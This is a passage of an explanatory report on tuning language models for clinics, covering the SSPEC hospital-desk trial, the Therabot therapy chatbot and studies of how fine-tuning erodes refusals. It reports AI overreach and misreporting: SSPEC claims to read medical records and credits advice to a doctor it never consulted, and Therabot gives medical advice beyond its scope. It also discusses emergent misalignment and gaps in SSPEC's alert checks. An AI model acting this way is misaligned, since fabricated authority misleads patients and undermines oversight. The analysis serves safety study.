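A study from the Mayo Clinic in the United States made a more even comparison. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that patients might ask after surgery: the base model, a fine-tuned version, a version with retrieval, and a version with both. Two experts wrote 600 questions and answers from published patient guidance, rather than from transcripts. The team trained on 450 of them and used the other 150 to choose settings. The retrieval versions looked up passages in about 360 pages of guidance.

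Three clinicians judged the replies without knowing which version produced them. On 120 questions about postoperative care, including 20 emergencies, the base model was right 85.0% of the time, the tuned model 90.8%, retrieval 91.7% and the combination of tuning and retrieval 96.7%. Only the combination was significantly better than the base model, and the three adapted versions did not differ significantly from one another.

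Fine-tuning did about as well as retrieval here, whereas at the reception desks site knowledge accounted for nearly all the improvement in factuality. The difference is probably due to what the models had to learn. The base model already contained most of the general advice about wounds and drains, as its 85% score shows. The experts also wrote the training answers from the same guidance that the retrieval versions consulted, so both methods had access to much the same facts. Prabha and colleagues drew the reference answers from this guidance too, which favoured all three adapted versions.

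The test also included 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which the model was supposed to decline. The base model declined none of them, retrieval declined 27, and the two tuned versions declined all 30. However, the adapted versions had instructions to refuse and the base model had none, and the same 30 questions were in the set that the team used to choose settings, so the result is not strong evidence that tuning keeps a model within its scope. As Prabha and colleagues acknowledge, it mainly shows that the models followed instructions on types of question the team had already used.

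Tuning cut the average reply from 562 words to 105, but the shorter replies were harder to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, which put them at a school grade level of 11.3, up from 9.7. This conflicts with SSPEC's result on whether tuning makes replies easier to read, although SSPEC's raters used their own judgment instead of a formula.

Other evidence does not settle which method is better. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (2026) reports 94.8% accuracy for retrieval alone, with the same base model but a different set of 250 questions. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of clinical uses, describes the methods' comparative effectiveness as unclear. For an institution, upkeep may matter more than a few points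 of accuracy. If the pharmacy moves, somebody can change one line of site knowledge that afternoon, but a model that learned the old location in training may keep giving it.

### How the alert brings in a nurse

In the trial, patients spoke into a microphone at the desk, and software turned their words into text for SSPEC. An alert system checked each reply for possible problems. If a reply failed the check, a nurse reviewed it and could change it before the software read it aloud to the patient.

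Sun and colleagues describe three checks. One compares the reply with a list of phrases that had come up when the model was out of its depth, such as "I'm a language model" or "I cannot furnish real-time data". It does this by converting each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer this score is to 1, the more alike the texts are in meaning. In another check, GPT-4 judges whether the reply is helpful, logical and safe. The last check tests whether the site knowledge supports the reply and whether the reply answers the question.

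The alert works best when the model sounds unsure. The list of phrases misses mistakes that are stated confidently, so only the other two checks can stop them. This could become a problem as tuning continues, because nurses never say "I'm a language model". A model trained on more of their conversations might stop saying it too, and would then set off fewer alerts without necessarily making fewer mistakes. None of the checks tests whether a machine should be answering the question at all, although GPT-4 might flag some medical advice as unsafe.

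The figures that Wan and colleagues report imply that the alert went off in 36 of the 1,080 conversations, correctly in 34 of them. It missed six of the 40 replies that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, which gives a sensitivity of 85%. With only 40 such replies, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%. The reported accuracy of 99.3% is high mostly because such replies were rare, and an alert that never went off would have scored 96.3%.

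About 97% of replies therefore reached patients without a nurse checking them. Erping Long, who led the research, similarly told the student magazine Yale Scientific that the technology can handle 95% of responses completely (*Introducing Your New Receptionist*). At a desk with 500 enquiries a day, the trial's rates would mean about 17 alerts and three missed replies. That may be tolerable when patients ask for directions to the car park, but less so when they ask about medicines.

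### Results of the trial

The trial took place at a hospital in Shenzhen. The researchers randomised 2,185 people, and analysed 1,080 who used SSPEC with nurse backup and 1,084 who spoke to a nurse as usual. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 out of 5 with SSPEC and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients had to repeat a question in 3.2% of SSPEC conversations and 14.4% of nurse-only conversations, and negative emotion came up in 2.4% and 7.8% respectively.

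Raters who did not know which group a reply came from found SSPEC's replies much more complete (4.37 against 3.42) and more empathetic (4.14 against 3.27). They found no significant difference in factuality or overall safety, so the benefit came from fuller and friendlier answers. For example, a nurse would send somebody to the fever clinic and then have to explain where it was, while SSPEC tended to give both pieces of information at once. The fall in negative emotion was partly to be expected, because software doesn't get irritated the way nurses do in many of the published examples.

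The nurses in the comparison group do not seem to have been unusually bad. At the six Shenzhen desks in the original recordings, patients repeated themselves in 18.5% of conversations, more than in the trial's comparison group. But the trial admitted only people aged 20 to 60 who could communicate well enough to take part, so it excluded older patients, who may struggle more with a microphone and a synthetic voice.

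*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) criticises the analysis because it appears to treat every patient as independent, even though the same twenty nurses switched between the two groups every four hours. A few brusque nurses could lower the scores of many patients, and treating those scores as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

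A rough calculation suggests that this would not overturn the main result. With 1,084 patients and 20 nurses, each nurse in the comparison group saw about 54 people. If the correlation in satisfaction between patients of the same nurse was 0.05 (an assumed figure), the effective number of patients is

1,084 / (1 + 53 × 0.05) ≈ 297

With an effective sample this small, the standard error of the difference between the groups rises to about 0.07, but the difference is 0.52, roughly seven times as large.

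More seriously, the trial did not track harm to patients, response times or the nurses' total workload, as El Arab and colleagues point out. Sending somebody to the wrong department may do no damage until an hour later, after the satisfaction questionnaire is complete. SSPEC's long replies take time to read aloud, and nurses have to stay available for alerts, so the trial can't show that the arrangement saved any work. In the 28 reports that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, human review was often the safeguard, but researchers rarely measured how much work it took.

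### Replies that scored badly for safety

Wan and colleagues published four SSPEC replies with low safety scores. The worst concerned a child with a cough who was now wheezing and had suddenly complained of difficulty breathing. The nurse suspected asthma, sent the family straight to the emergency department and promised to warn the staff there. SSPEC's reply also mentioned asthma, but directed the family to the paediatric department on the third floor, by lift or stairs. It mentioned only at the end that difficulty breathing might need emergency treatment, and then gave the location of the emergency department.

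This was an error rather than overreach, because SSPEC was meant to choose the department. The site knowledge may have contributed. Under one statement, all children under 14 go to paediatrics, and under another, emergencies go to the emergency department. SSPEC's reply follows them in that order. If this is the cause, writing down which rule takes priority would fix it without retraining.

In another case, a man asked whether the hospital reimbursed parking fees. SSPEC replied that it did so only for inpatients. The nurse recognised him from an earlier question about admission, checked that he had now been admitted, and told him how to get a voucher. SSPEC's statement was roughly correct, but its failure to ask whether he was an inpatient was an omission. When he explained, SSPEC told him what to do. The reply still got the lowest safety score, 1, because it could have cost him money. The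 reply about the child also scored 1. Two systems can therefore have the same average safety score even if one loses people parking money and the other delays care for a child who can't breathe.

The third example is also a plain error. A patient who was already in Building 1 asked how to get there and got directions along a corridor.

The clearest possible cases of overreach are among the replies the researchers present as successes. A patient due for a gastroscopy the next day asked about eating and drinking. The nurse asked to see the paperwork, read it and told the patient to stop after midnight. SSPEC's reply began, "let me pull up your medical record", and then gave the same advice, attributing it to the patient's doctor. In another example, it cited "the prescription information in our system" when telling somebody how often to take vitamins. The published descriptions of SSPEC mention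 no connection to patients' records. If it had none, it invented the doctor's order, much as CLAIR claimed to have ordered a urine test. General fasting advice was within SSPEC's scope, but attributing that advice to a doctor whose instructions it had not seen was surely overreach.

The fasting advice matched what the nurse read from the paperwork, so a rater comparing the two replies could easily miss the problem. The vitamin reply even scored 4 for empathy, while the nurse's scored 2. The same fasting advice could harm a patient whose doctor had given different instructions, perhaps because of diabetes.

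SSPEC also failed by saying too little. When a patient wanted a vaccination, it replied that it was a language model and not an actual hospital, and suggested following local media. The nurse said that the hospital did not offer vaccinations but a community hospital did. The site knowledge contained this fact, so SSPEC could have given the same answer. The base model's habit of disclaiming persisted despite both the prompt and the fine-tuning.

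### What happened to the nurses' corrections

A hospital for blood diseases in Tianjin used a later version of SSPEC to answer patients' questions about their illness and treatment. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, interviewed the 16 nurses who had worked with it for six months. This version used a small open model, chinese-alpaca-2-7b, instead of GPT-3.5. The nurses now read the conversations afterwards instead of following them live, and went back to the patient if something was wrong or missing.

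Nurses then correct an answer only after the patient has read it, and one nurse said that patients may be left with inaccurate information "if we forget to check afterwards". Another described having to revise content that did not fit the patient's situation. A nurse with two years of experience felt she needed more knowledge because she now had to judge whether the model was right. The nurses also believed they were still responsible for the quality of the education.

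The nurses also saw benefits. One said patients no longer kept stopping her with the same questions. Another found that patients asked the model things they would never ask a nurse, such as their chances of survival. That is useful for the nurses to know, but it also means a system may get harder questions than those in recordings of staff. The interviewer had helped to coordinate the trial of this version, so the nurses may have held back some criticism.

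No one appears to have trained SSPEC on the nurses' changes. Sun and colleagues write that nurses' reviews come with "feedback provided to improve SSPEC's performance", and mention repeated refinement through training and trials. But neither they nor Wan and colleagues describe turning a nurse's corrected reply into a training example. The nurses in Tianjin describe passing their corrections on to patients, not to the model.

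The trial would have provided little training data anyway. Its 36 alerts could have produced at most 36 corrected replies, fewer than the 50 examples that Microsoft suggests as a starting point. At that rate, a hospital would need about 30,000 enquiries to collect 1,000 corrections. These would come only from replies that the alert caught, since the six it missed reached patients uncorrected.

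## Three training sets for one therapy chatbot: Therabot

The PreA and SSPEC teams trained models on recordings of local staff. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire also began with conversations between real people, but the results were so poor that they wrote their own training conversations instead. Their chatbot, Therabot, offers psychotherapy by text in a smartphone app. Clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and psychiatrist Michael Heinz have been developing it since 2019. The case involves no telephone calls, the recordings did not come from the team's own clinic, and the university runs the model on its own servers. But the team tried three kinds of training conversation for the same job, so the case is directly relevant to whether recordings make good examples.

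### Peer-support forums

The first training set was hundreds of thousands of conversations from online forums where people with mental health problems talk to each other. The team chose them because there is evidence that cancer survivors who use such forums have better mental health. To test the model, the researchers typed that they were feeling depressed and asked what to do. As Jacobson recalls in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, the model replied that it felt depressed every day, had a hard time getting out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

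That is a fairly normal reply on a forum. The people who answer are often ill themselves, and many respond to a stranger's story with their own. This can comfort the stranger because the writer has been through the same thing. The model learned to write such replies but had no such experience, so its replies lacked that source of comfort and could make a depressed person feel worse. Forum members also switch between asking for help and giving it, so the data had no consistent helper for the model to imitate.

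### Therapy training videos

The team then trained a second model on thousands of videos that trainee psychologists watch to learn how therapy works. In each, a therapist talks with a real patient or an actor playing one. Given the same opening message, the second model answered "mm hmm". Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their parents. On the podcast Depresh Mode, Jacobson says it blamed the user's relationship with their mother when nobody had mentioned her. Clinicians found only about one in ten of its replies acceptable and suited to the user. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the researchers describe both early models as "dramatic failures".

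The training loss helps to explain the "mm hmm". Suppose that therapists say it in 20% of their turns and otherwise say something specific, worded differently each time. Each specific reply then has a tiny probability, so "mm hmm" is by far the most likely single reply. A system set to favour likely replies will produce it much more often than the therapists did. A patient in the room will carry on talking after a nod and an "mm hmm", but a chatbot user who has asked a question is left without an answer.

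Call transcripts probably have this problem too, because a nurse who can't nod has to say "mm hmm" or "okay" to show she is listening. A clinic could delete these turns before training, but this would not fix the remark about the mother. A therapist who makes such a remark has usually heard about the patient's childhood first, and can watch how the patient takes it. The model seems to have learned that these remarks come up after a few turns, but not what justifies them. Similarly, PreA's tuned copy learned to ask few questions from doctors who could also examine their patients.

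Even very good therapy sessions might have taught the model the wrong pace. Jacobson says psychologists may interview someone for three to six hours before starting treatment. Users of the app would not accept answering many questions without getting any help, so the team designed Therabot to address the immediate problem early on.

### Dialogues written for the purpose

For the third training set, the team wrote both sides of each conversation. Writers worked chapter by chapter through the manuals of therapies that had succeeded in randomised trials, and picked out techniques that would work in a chat. Most came from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The writers then invented a patient with a problem and a personality, and wrote what Therabot should ideally say at each point. A second member of the team reviewed every dialogue before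 it went into the training data.

About six months before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the team approved of about 90% of the replies from a model trained on these dialogues, up from 10%. The comparison is rough because Jacobson gave both figures in interviews, the team was judging its own work by the standard it had written into the dialogues, and the underlying models may have changed in between. But the rise is probably too large for these factors to explain fully, and it is consistent with the experience at Vanderbilt, where a few thousand rewritten replies greatly improved CLAIR.

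The drawback is the labour. More than 100 people, including postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot. That total, about 50 years of full-time work for one person, covers all of the development, not only the writing. Few clinics could put in that many hours, but a clinic with a narrower scope would need to write much less.

Writing the dialogues also let the team set limits on what Therabot would do. For example, if a user says "I love you", Therabot should ask what makes the user feel that way rather than say it back. Recordings of therapy might contain few or no examples of this. The team also wrote dialogues about suicidal crises, because Jacobson did not want Therabot to end the conversation with someone who might not seek help anywhere else.

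The researchers then spent about two years looking for dangerous replies. Earlier versions, for instance, would help a user lose weight without accounting for a possible eating disorder. The researchers also argued with the model about the ethics of suicide to see whether its replies would endorse suicide. Whenever a reply fell short, they added new training data, and they continued until they found no more such faults. The team therefore trained Therabot on staff corrections, but those corrections came from the team's own tests, not from conversations with patients.

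### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited from the public through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to start a conversation, and for another four they could keep using it without prompts. People on the waiting list could seek other treatment.

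Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures do not subtract the improvement in the waiting-list group. The Mental Elf's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, gives both groups' changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 on the waiting list, a difference of 3.71 points. More than half of the Therabot group's improvement would therefore probably have happened without Therabot.

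That is still a substantial benefit. After four weeks, the groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and by 0.82 on weight concerns (0.26 to 1.37). By the usual rule of thumb, effects above 0.8 are large, but both intervals include much smaller effects.

Participants knew whether they had Therabot, and they rated their own symptoms, so hope or disappointment could have affected their answers. They had volunteered for a study of a chatbot, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Jacobson says the benefits were about as large as those of the best in-person therapy, but he is comparing them with results from other trials. In *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, a 2025 interview with The Dartmouth, he said the team wanted to test Therabot directly against human therapists next.

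The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from fine-tuning, because no participant used an untuned model with a good prompt. Jacobson says his team tested general models during development and often found them unsafe, but he gives no figures.

### What staff stepped in to do

Staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Jacobson says Therabot responded appropriately in the 15 safety cases, and that staff contacted those participants to make sure they had further support.

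Heinz and colleagues give "providing medical advice" as their example of an inappropriate reply. Several participants described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection in detail and asked how to treat it. Therabot overreached by answering when it should have sent them to a doctor, even if the advice was sound. Jacobson considers the advice "fairly reasonable", though he is a psychologist, not a physician. Heinz and colleagues do not say how many of the 13 corrections concerned medical advice.

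Therabot probably did not learn this from its training dialogues, which were about psychotherapy. The models it was built on had been trained on huge amounts of general text, which would have included plenty about infections. So a model can overreach even if none of its training examples show staff doing so. To prevent this, the writers would have had to include dialogues in which users ask medical questions, and Jacobson says the team had not anticipated such questions.

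A clinic's recordings have the advantage of showing what people really ask, including things a writer wouldn't think of. The clinic could keep the callers' side of its transcripts and write new replies for the chatbot. This would take less work than inventing both sides, and the chatbot wouldn't learn to copy the staff.

The corrections were rare relative to the amount of conversation. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 in total, and staff made one correction for roughly every 2,000 messages. But if each correction concerned a different participant, about one in eight of the people with access to Therabot received a reply that staff had to correct, within two months at most.

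These counts are probably more complete than SSPEC's, because staff read everything rather than relying on an alert. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson read every message to and from Therabot, nearly always within about an hour, and colleagues read them too. Software also checked for signs of danger, such as suicidal intent. When it found any, it paged the team, and a crisis button in the app began flashing, with options to call or text for help.

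But the staff read Therabot's replies only after participants had received them, whereas a nurse at SSPEC's desk could change a flagged reply before the patient heard it. When Therabot gave medical advice, staff had to contact the recipients and recommend that they see a doctor, and someone could have acted on the advice in the meantime.

Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team has never trained Therabot on study conversations, because this would require every participant's consent and removing names is not enough to hide their identities. The researchers could still write a new dialogue in which an invented user asks about an infection, as they did for faults they found before the trial. That would teach the model the right reply without using a participant's words, but neither Heinz nor Jacobson describes doing this after the trial.

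### Supervision and wider use since the trial

In August 2026, Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the public. Geisel News' *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), published the month before, quoted Jacobson contrasting his team's "slower road" with the rush to release untested products, and announced an essay by him in *Science*. The two founders now have a commercial interest in Therabot. They have set up a company, Therabot Labs, and Jacobson has worked on licensing the technology and finding funding, according to Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026).

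In 2025 Jacobson hoped for clearance of Therabot from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Heinz now doubts that the FDA will ever approve it, because the agency is used to judging products that stay the same, such as drugs.

Therabot has kept changing. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the trial used tuned versions of two open models, Falcon and Llama 2, and that the team moves to newer models as they come out. (Valley News reports that the team trained its model "from scratch", but this probably refers to the training data.) Jacobson expects a new model trained on the same dialogues to behave much like the old one, but the trial's safety results may not apply to models it didn't test. A clinic with a hosted model could also reuse its training examples when the provider retires the base model, though unlike Dartmouth it would depend on the provider for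 the timing.

Some states may require closer supervision than the trial had. According to Valley News, a Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed professional to check any mental health advice that an AI writes before a patient sees it. Reading replies within an hour after they are sent would not meet that requirement.

Jacobson told Hepburn that future trials will still have human oversight but will rely more on the software that detects risk, since nobody can read every message if thousands of people use the system. The risks he lists are suicide, self-harm, aggression, substance use and eating disorders. He does not list requests for medical advice, which led to the one kind of inappropriate reply that Heinz and colleagues name. The team could now add these requests, but it found out about them only because people were reading every message.

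## What medical fine-tuning does to a model's refusals

Therabot gave advice about infections although its training dialogues covered only psychotherapy. A hosted model that a clinic has tuned may be no more cautious. Its developers have already trained it to decline some requests, but fine-tuning can weaken that training, even when every example in the training file is harmless.

A model trained only to predict text has no particular habit of refusing. Developers add one afterwards, largely by training the model on dangerous requests paired with replies that decline them. The habit therefore depends on the same weights that a customer's fine-tuning changes. A typical customer's file answers every question and contains no refusals, so the model may learn to answer questions in general, including ones it used to refuse, or it may learn only to answer the kind in the file.

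### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence of the second outcome. They tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and gave it 330 harmful instructions. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Tuning on Dolly, another harmless collection, had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

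Adding examples of refusals to the training file helped only partly. With 250 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, both still about four times the rate before tuning.

Later work shows that the effect depends heavily on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers 138 tuned copies of eight open models, each trained on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of the copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all of these had been trained on general or programming instructions. Copies trained on school maths problems or MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, mostly refused about as often as before.

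The changes could be large. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, but with 34% to 59% after adapter training on instructions. Training all of its weights instead raised compliance to between 54% and 84%.

Tuning on medical exam questions isn't reliably safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning the same Llama model on MedQA substantially weakened its refusals. It isn't clear why the results conflict, but the two experiments may have differed in the amount of training or the answer format.

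The researchers also examined what changed inside the 138 copies. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the tuned copies. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every copy, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But just before the reply began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the copies with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

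So the tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but that information led to a refusal less often. A probe can't show which information a model uses, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also locates the damage on the output side. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take audio input, so a clinic wouldn't avoid the problem by training on recordings instead of transcripts.

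Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that the danger comes from training a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, even harmless ones. Call transcripts could well contain answers to such questions, for instance when a nurse tells a caller how much of a drug to take. They also resemble general instructions more than exam questions, since callers ask about many things and staff reply in their own words. But staff sometimes decline a question and pass it to a doctor, which rarely happens in Alpaca's answers. No study has measured the combined effect of these influences for calls.

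Most of these tests use requests such as how to rob a bank, which a clinic's callers are unlikely to make. The clinic cares more about ordinary questions outside its system's scope, and a base model might not decline those, as the Mayo Clinic study found with Gemini. A clinic therefore can't rely on the base model's refusals to keep the system within scope, even if tuning leaves them intact.

### Medical models compared with their base models

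In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) ran a test closer to hospital work. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a room with three patients. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, and could refuse or choose an action for the robot. The instructions included ignoring a sounding emergency alarm and giving a patient medicine labelled for somebody else. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

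The models violated them in 54.4% of cases on average, with individual rates from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones. Models refused theft and destruction more reliably than instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a medical device. One device instruction was to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine. A nurse might do this properly, so it is wrong mostly because the robot lacks the authority. Such overreach is harder for a model to recognise than vandalism, and it is also the kind that would mostly arise on a telephone line.

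Fourteen of the tested models were medical versions of general models that were also in the test. Their violation rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than that of their base models, but only seven improved and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.45). The UltraMedical models violated the principles less often than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models violated them more often. Violations rose in the small version of MedGemma and fell in the large one.

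The developers' methods probably explain part of this. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training on clinical questions rewards compliance and can make a model refuse less often unless developers take care to preserve its refusals. UltraMedical's Llama 3.1 version also had several rounds of preference tuning, which might have helped. But the models differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

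The effect also depends on how often the original model refused. The Llama models in the test, on which many of the medical versions were built, violated the principles in 80.7% of cases on average, so they had few refusals to lose. The small average difference is therefore consistent with the large losses in models that began by refusing almost everything. A clinic fine-tuning a cautious hosted model is closer to that second situation.

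### Choosing training examples at two levels

One way to limit the damage is to choose the training examples more carefully. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) started with about 100,000 questions that patients had asked doctors on a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.7% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe. In one exchange, a patient had pain and a swollen neck after dental treatment and was about to fly out for a diving trip. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers, with doses.

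The rating criteria also count individual prescriptions and treatment decisions as unsafe when they go beyond an AI assistant's proper role, even though a doctor may be entitled to make them. The low figure therefore does not mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were medically unsound.

GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 of the answers to be safer. Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these in three rounds, and the approved versions became the reference set. The other 20,000 went unreviewed into a pool of candidates, along with 5,000 of the original high-risk answers. The method had to select which candidates to keep without labels distinguishing the rewritten answers from the originals.

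It gives every candidate example *zᵢ* an importance *vᵢ*, with an average of 1. The inner problem is to train the model on the candidates, counting each one according to its importance. With *θ* for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss on one example and *N* for the number of candidates, this means finding

θ*(v) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ vᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

The outer problem is to choose the importances so that the resulting model does well on the *M* clinician-approved examples *sⱼ*:

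choose v to minimise (1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(v); sⱼ)

If giving more importance to the dentist's reply makes the trained model worse at predicting approved answers, solving the outer problem lowers that reply's importance. An exact solution would mean retraining the model for every set of importances, so Shi and colleagues use a shortcut. At each step, they draw one approved example and one candidate, and adjust the model slightly to fit both. They then reduce the candidate's importance according to how badly the model still fits it. Because the average importance stays at 1, candidates that the model fits poorly lose importance to the others. An unusual but good answer could also lose importance this way.

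An earlier method, SEAL, tended to concentrate importance on a few candidate examples. On one dataset, 5% of the candidates received 42% of the total importance, which left the rest too close to zero to rank reliably. Shi and colleagues add a penalty for uneven importance, which cut that share to 13%. They then keep the 80% of candidates ranked most important.

They measured medical skill with HealthBench, which scores replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. They measured safety with PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 risky questions of the kind patients ask. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 57.3% of these questions when trained on all the candidates, 64.7% when trained on SEAL's selection and 69.3% when trained on the new method's selection. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 79.8%, 82.6% and 85.6%. On medical skill, the new method scored best for Llama and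 slightly below the best for Qwen.

The new method's 4.6-point lead over SEAL is less convincing than it looks, partly because the researchers used only one random seed. Keeping a random 80% of the candidates also raised Llama's safety rate, by 5.6 points, although a random choice should leave the proportion of bad answers about the same.

A second experiment mixed the safer data, meaning the approved examples and the selected candidates, with 50,000 unscreened exchanges. Changing the proportions had a much larger effect:

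| Safer data in the mix | Llama skill score | Llama safe replies | Qwen skill score | Qwen safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off, because safety keeps rising as the share of safer data grows, while skill peaks partway. Going from half to all safer data lowered Llama's skill by 1.5 points and raised its safety by 19 points. For a patient-facing line, that looks well worth it.

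The results don't include the two models before tuning, so it's unclear whether even the best version was as safe as the original. A clinic with a hosted model has no access to the weights, so it couldn't use that model to select examples. It could select them with a small open model and upload them to the provider, but the experiments didn't test whether examples selected with one model suit another. Rewriting answers and having clinicians check them works with any provider, and may have produced most of the benefit here.

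### Training on bad medical advice

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, demonstrated this at OpenAI with advice in several fields, including health. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer.

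Copies trained on wrong answers, whether subtle or obvious, became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect. In a parallel experiment, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that imitating a malicious one makes the wrong answers easier to predict. Training therefore strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

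Smaller open models trained on bad medical advice can give misaligned answers more than a quarter of the time. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained a Qwen model on half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. It gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time on a standard set of 56 questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a rate of 26.8% on 168 questions outside medicine for another model trained on bad medical advice.

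Fine-tuning data can cause misalignment even when most of it is correct. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% were wrong. At 5%, the replies still looked normal, but activity associated with the malicious character had already risen inside the model, where a customer using a hosted model can't see it.

The effect can be easy to reverse. Training on insecure computer code had made a copy of GPT-4o misaligned, and Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice left a misalignment rate of 0.5%. Epifano reduced the medical model's rate from 28.5% to 2.4% with 1,712 corrected answers. The same number of ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the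 original questions, so a clinic wouldn't need to find every bad example to repair a model this way.

Epifano also compared correcting bad examples with deleting them before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers left the misalignment rate at 26.8%, while correcting the same quarter lowered it to 19.5%. If the result holds for call transcripts, replacing a nurse's drug advice with a hand-off would work better than giving it a weight of 0, which effectively deletes it.

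Nurses on ordinary calls don't deliberately give bad advice. They make mistakes, but presumably not in a quarter of their answers, and their mistakes don't consistently tend to harm the caller. There is no good evidence that tuning on a clinic's calls would produce a model that recommends crimes such as robbing banks. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few training steps on ordinary human-written data. But broad misalignment from such data appeared only when the tuned model was already somewhat incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

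A clinic can't judge a tuned model by the subjects in its training file alone, and it can't rely on medical exam scores either. In Epifano's experiments, scores on multiple-choice medical tests stayed within one point of the original model's, while the quality of written answers to patients varied by more than 50 points out of 100.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base model

A clinic can check for lost caution by giving the tuned model and its base model the same out-of-scope questions, with the same system prompt and settings. Clinicians then mark each reply as an answer or a hand-off, without knowing which model wrote it. The questions should come from calls the clinic kept out of training, keep the callers' own words, and include more than borderline cases. In the 138-copy study, most of the harmful requests that got through after tuning were ones the probe had not rated as borderline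 in the original model.

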